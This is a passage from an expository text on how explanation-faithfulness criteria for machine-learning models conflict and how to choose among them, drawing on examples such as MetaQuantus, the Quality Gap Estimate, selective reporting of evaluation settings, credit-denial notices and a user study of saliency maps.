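The disagreements on CIFAR-10 might be due to noise or badly chosen settings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that criteria can conflict even without noise.

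In their example, a model has four yes-or-no features and returns 20 when all four are 1. Setting a single feature to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The output is 1 if only the first and second features are kept, 7 if only the second and third are kept, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. The table gives scores for three attributions of this output. Infidelity is computed here by removing one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use each attribution's two highest-scoring features.

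| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is best by one criterion. The first lists exactly how much the output changes when each feature is removed, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency. It also has the worst comprehensiveness, because the other two features still produce 6.

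The conflict arises because the features interact. If the model only added up four positive contributions, the list of those contributions would be best by all three criteria. Shanklin and colleagues chose the function to produce the conflict, so the proof doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in trained models. But it does show that better measurement can't always bring the criteria into agreement.

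### Small and large disturbances

Hedström and colleagues met the same problem on a network that classifies handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. The gradient ranked first of three explainers by one faithfulness criterion and last by another. Their framework, MetaQuantus, is meant to help researchers decide which criteria deserve trust. It works roughly as follows:

1. Fix the explainer and the criterion, and score the explanations.
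2. Disturb the input or the model's weights so slightly that the predicted class stays the same, and score the explanations again. The scores should hardly change. This property is called noise resilience.
3. Disturb the input or the weights so much that the original prediction no longer holds, and score them once more. The scores should now change clearly. This property is called adversary reactivity.

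The tests disturb only the input and the model because the effect of those changes on the prediction can be measured. If they altered the explanation directly, nobody could say how much the evaluation score should change.

The first requirement assumes that a model's reasons stay the same when its prediction does. This is usually reasonable for very small disturbances, but a model with two sufficient reasons for its answer could switch from one to the other without changing the answer. A valid criterion might then give a different score, and MetaQuantus would penalize it for the change.

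Passing both tests doesn't show that a criterion measures faithfulness, and Hedström and colleagues say the tests can assess only reliability. For example, a criterion could multiply the model's confidence by the share of the heatmap near the centre of the picture. A little noise would hardly change the score, while random weights would usually lower it by destroying the model's confidence. The criterion would probably pass both tests, yet it would reward explainers for pointing at the middle of the picture.

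The two repaired randomisation tests are a real example. One or the other always scored highest under MetaQuantus, even though Efficient MPRT ignores where in the image the attribution lies. MetaQuantus is therefore more useful for rejecting criteria than for approving them. A criterion is unsuitable for choosing an explainer if its scores change sharply when a photograph changes imperceptibly, or stay the same when the network is randomised.

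### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

Even a reliable score can be hard to interpret by itself. A score of 0.6 might be excellent for one prediction and ordinary for another, depending on what other explanations would get. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose comparing each explanation with one that ranks the features in the opposite order. If the attribution is $(0.1, -0.1, 9, 4)$, its inverse is $(4, 9, -0.1, 0.1)$, with the same numbers handed out in reverse. The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is

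$$\text{QGE} = \Psi(e) - \Psi(e_{\text{inv}}),$$

where $\Psi$ is any criterion for which higher is better, $e$ is the explanation and $e_{\text{inv}}$ is its inverse.

The OR function shows why this can help. Suppose the criterion starts from an empty input, restores features in the order of their scores, and adds up the model's outputs. At $(1, 1)$, an attribution that ranks $x_1$ first gets outputs of 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2, whether the model computes OR or uses only $x_1$. The inverse attribution ranks $x_2$ first. Under OR, its total is also 2, so the gap is 0 and the order evidently didn't matter. If the model uses only $x_1$, the inverse gets 0, 0 and 1, for a total of 1, so the gap is 1.

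The usual alternative is to compare an explanation with a random one, which is unreliable unless one averages over many random explanations. Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested both methods on two tables with so few columns that they could score every possible ordering, 3,628,800 for one and 362,880 for the other. On the larger set, QGE ranked 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original criterion. The random method needed more than six random explanations per comparison to match this, while QGE needs only one inverse explanation.

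This result shows that QGE can put a score in context with little computation, but agreement with the original criterion is not evidence of validity. If the criterion rewards the wrong thing, the gap does too. For the criterion in their main experiment, the gap equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, apart from a constant that is the same for every explanation. Picard and colleagues found that rankings by this difference still changed with the replacement value.

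### Choosing the settings after seeing the ranking

Even without annotations, a researcher's expectations can affect the result. Suppose a researcher tests a promising new explainer by replacing image patches with black, and the explainer comes last. The researcher suspects, correctly, that black patches are unnatural and tries blurring instead. The explainer now comes first, and the paper reports the results with blurring. Each step is defensible, but the researcher checked the method because the result was unwelcome, and would probably not have questioned the black patches if the explainer had come first with them.

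Chance alone can make an explainer look best in some setting. If five explainers are equally good and the winner in each setting is random, any given explainer has an 89% chance of winning at least once in ten independent settings ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). Real settings aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers can try many settings by varying the patch size, the replacement value, the number of steps and the criterion itself. When a paper recommends the criterion on which its own explainer does best, as *Making Sense of Dependence* did with deletion, readers can't tell whether the reason for recommending it came before or after the result.

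Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the choice of settings as a possible way to attack an evaluation. By changing settings in ways that would seem innocent to a reader, they greatly changed the outcome across several datasets, models and explainers. No true explanation exists to show which settings are best, so researchers usually copy them from similar studies, and a reader has little basis for objecting to an unusual choice. A supporter of gradient times input could easily report only the CIFAR-10 results with average colours, and a supporter of SHAP only those with random colours.

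As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking explainers across many settings instead of one. The table gives an invented example.

| Explainer | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

Each explainer wins in at least one setting, so the developer of any of them could truthfully report a win. B has the best average rank. Reporting the average makes manipulation harder but not impossible, because someone still has to choose the settings. With only the first and third settings, all three explainers have an average rank of 2. Fixing the list of settings before running any explainer would help with this problem. Neither averaging nor fixing the list can remove a bias that all the settings share, such as a tendency to reward compact heatmaps.

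*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which introduces a large benchmark, warns that relying on one or a few criteria invites selection bias and hides conflicts between the results of different criteria. Using more criteria is good advice, but averaging ones that measure different things may produce a score that doesn't answer any question people have.

### Letting the use decide

Rawal and colleagues set out principles that every good criterion should satisfy and designed AXE to follow them. Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is one correct criterion. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but an attribution or a set of highlighted words isn't a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy. Highlighting "dull" and "endless" in a film review could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests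 the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second.

They describe a criterion by three choices. The comparison determines which altered inputs to use, the assessment determines what counts as a good response from the model, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They show that eight published criteria fit this form, including the five in the table.

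| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Subtract random amounts from the features | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change, with a minus sign | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Actual fall in the output, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| AOPC | Replace the top features, a few more each time | Fall in the output | Average |
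| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Fall in the output | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | Output that remains, minus the original output | Single comparison |

AOPC and comprehensiveness, for instance, use the same assessment and differ only in the inputs they compare. Retraining tests such as ROAR don't fit the scheme because they change the model as well as the input.

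Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a criterion should justify each of the three choices by what the explanation is for. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, take a similar view of heatmaps. A heatmap used to teach another model the outlines of objects should cover the whole object, while a deletion test may be enough for an audit. The dispute over suppressor variables can be understood in the same way, since it is about whether an attribution is a claim about the model or about the world.

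This account is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which clearly test different claims. It is less convincing for the choice between grey patches and random colours, since hardly anyone wants to know how a classifier would respond to a horse partly replaced by coloured noise. The disagreement in that case looks more like measurement error, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such choices are part of the claim or part of how it is measured. Their approach also needs a safeguard against bias, because a researcher could pick a favourite criterion first and think of a use for it afterwards.

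### Reasons for refusing credit

The main example in Shanklin and colleagues comes from American consumer law. A lender that refuses an application must send a notice giving the principal reasons, and official guidance requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

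Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in a notice when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method amounts to ranking possible notices by a variant of faithfulness correlation, and they ask whether the purpose of the notices justifies ranking them that way.

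They find fairly clear support for a reference profile close to the boundary between approval and refusal. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the methods suggested in the official guidance compares applicants with others who only just passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. A notice based on that profile might name something that many approved applicants also lack.

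Using Shapley values is harder to justify. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
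| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the records had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution, because it leaves out both factors when either is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the OR function. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule. Their analysis settles one choice and shows what a defender of the other would have to argue, which is more than a comparison of average scores could do. It also shows that an explainer can divide up a score difference perfectly and still produce a notice that fails the person who receives it.

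### Do the scores predict what people learn?

If the purpose of an explanation is to help people understand a model, researchers can measure directly whether it does. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared such measurements with seven mathematical scores. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw heatmaps from one explainer for 12 kinds of object that a ResNet50 network classifies. For each kind, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps, estimated the network's accuracy from 0 to 100%, and then judged which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

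| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Participants estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, although guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven scores. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Before the study, Kares and colleagues had registered their prediction that guided backpropagation would do best with users, so readers can see that the result went against their expectations.

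Grad-CAM's advantage was small. Its heatmaps were overlaid on the photograph and guided backpropagation's were not, which may have made Grad-CAM easier to read, although everyone also saw the original pictures. Without a group that saw no heatmaps, the study can't show whether any of the explainers helped.

Kares and colleagues also examined whether participants made smaller errors on the kinds of object whose heatmaps scored better. For guided backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores went with smaller errors. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, errors were smaller when a larger share of the heatmap was inside the box. But for LIME, better insertion scores went with larger errors. For Grad-CAM and LIME, errors were smaller when the heatmaps were less stable under slight changes to the picture, even though instability is supposed to be a defect.

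These associations are weaker evidence than their significance tests suggest. They are based on only 12 kinds of object, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between objects. If most people guess about 75% whatever they see, their errors will be small for any object on which the network's accuracy is near 75%. A score that happens to be high for those objects will then seem to predict understanding.

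One of the surprising results may come from reading a score in the wrong direction. Two of the seven scores measure how concentrated a heatmap is, and they rank the explainers in opposite orders. Kares and colleagues describe one of them, sparseness, as a count of non-zero values, and treat a low value as a sign of a concise heatmap. But their sparseness values lie between 0.43 and 0.81, so they can't be counts. They look more like an index of inequality, which is higher when a few pixels have most of the attribution. If so, the two scores agree, and guided backpropagation does best on five scores instead of four. More concise heatmaps would then go with smaller errors for guided backpropagation and LIME, as one would expect.

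The study gives good reason not to substitute these scores for testing explanations on people. It provides much less evidence about whether the scores measure faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap can be hard to read and a person can guess a network's accuracy without knowing what it relied on. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may be the better choice for regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Their count is a poor basis for that suggestion because it includes scores for conciseness and agreement with human-drawn boxes. None of the seven scores would reveal guided backpropagation's known insensitivity to a network's last layer.
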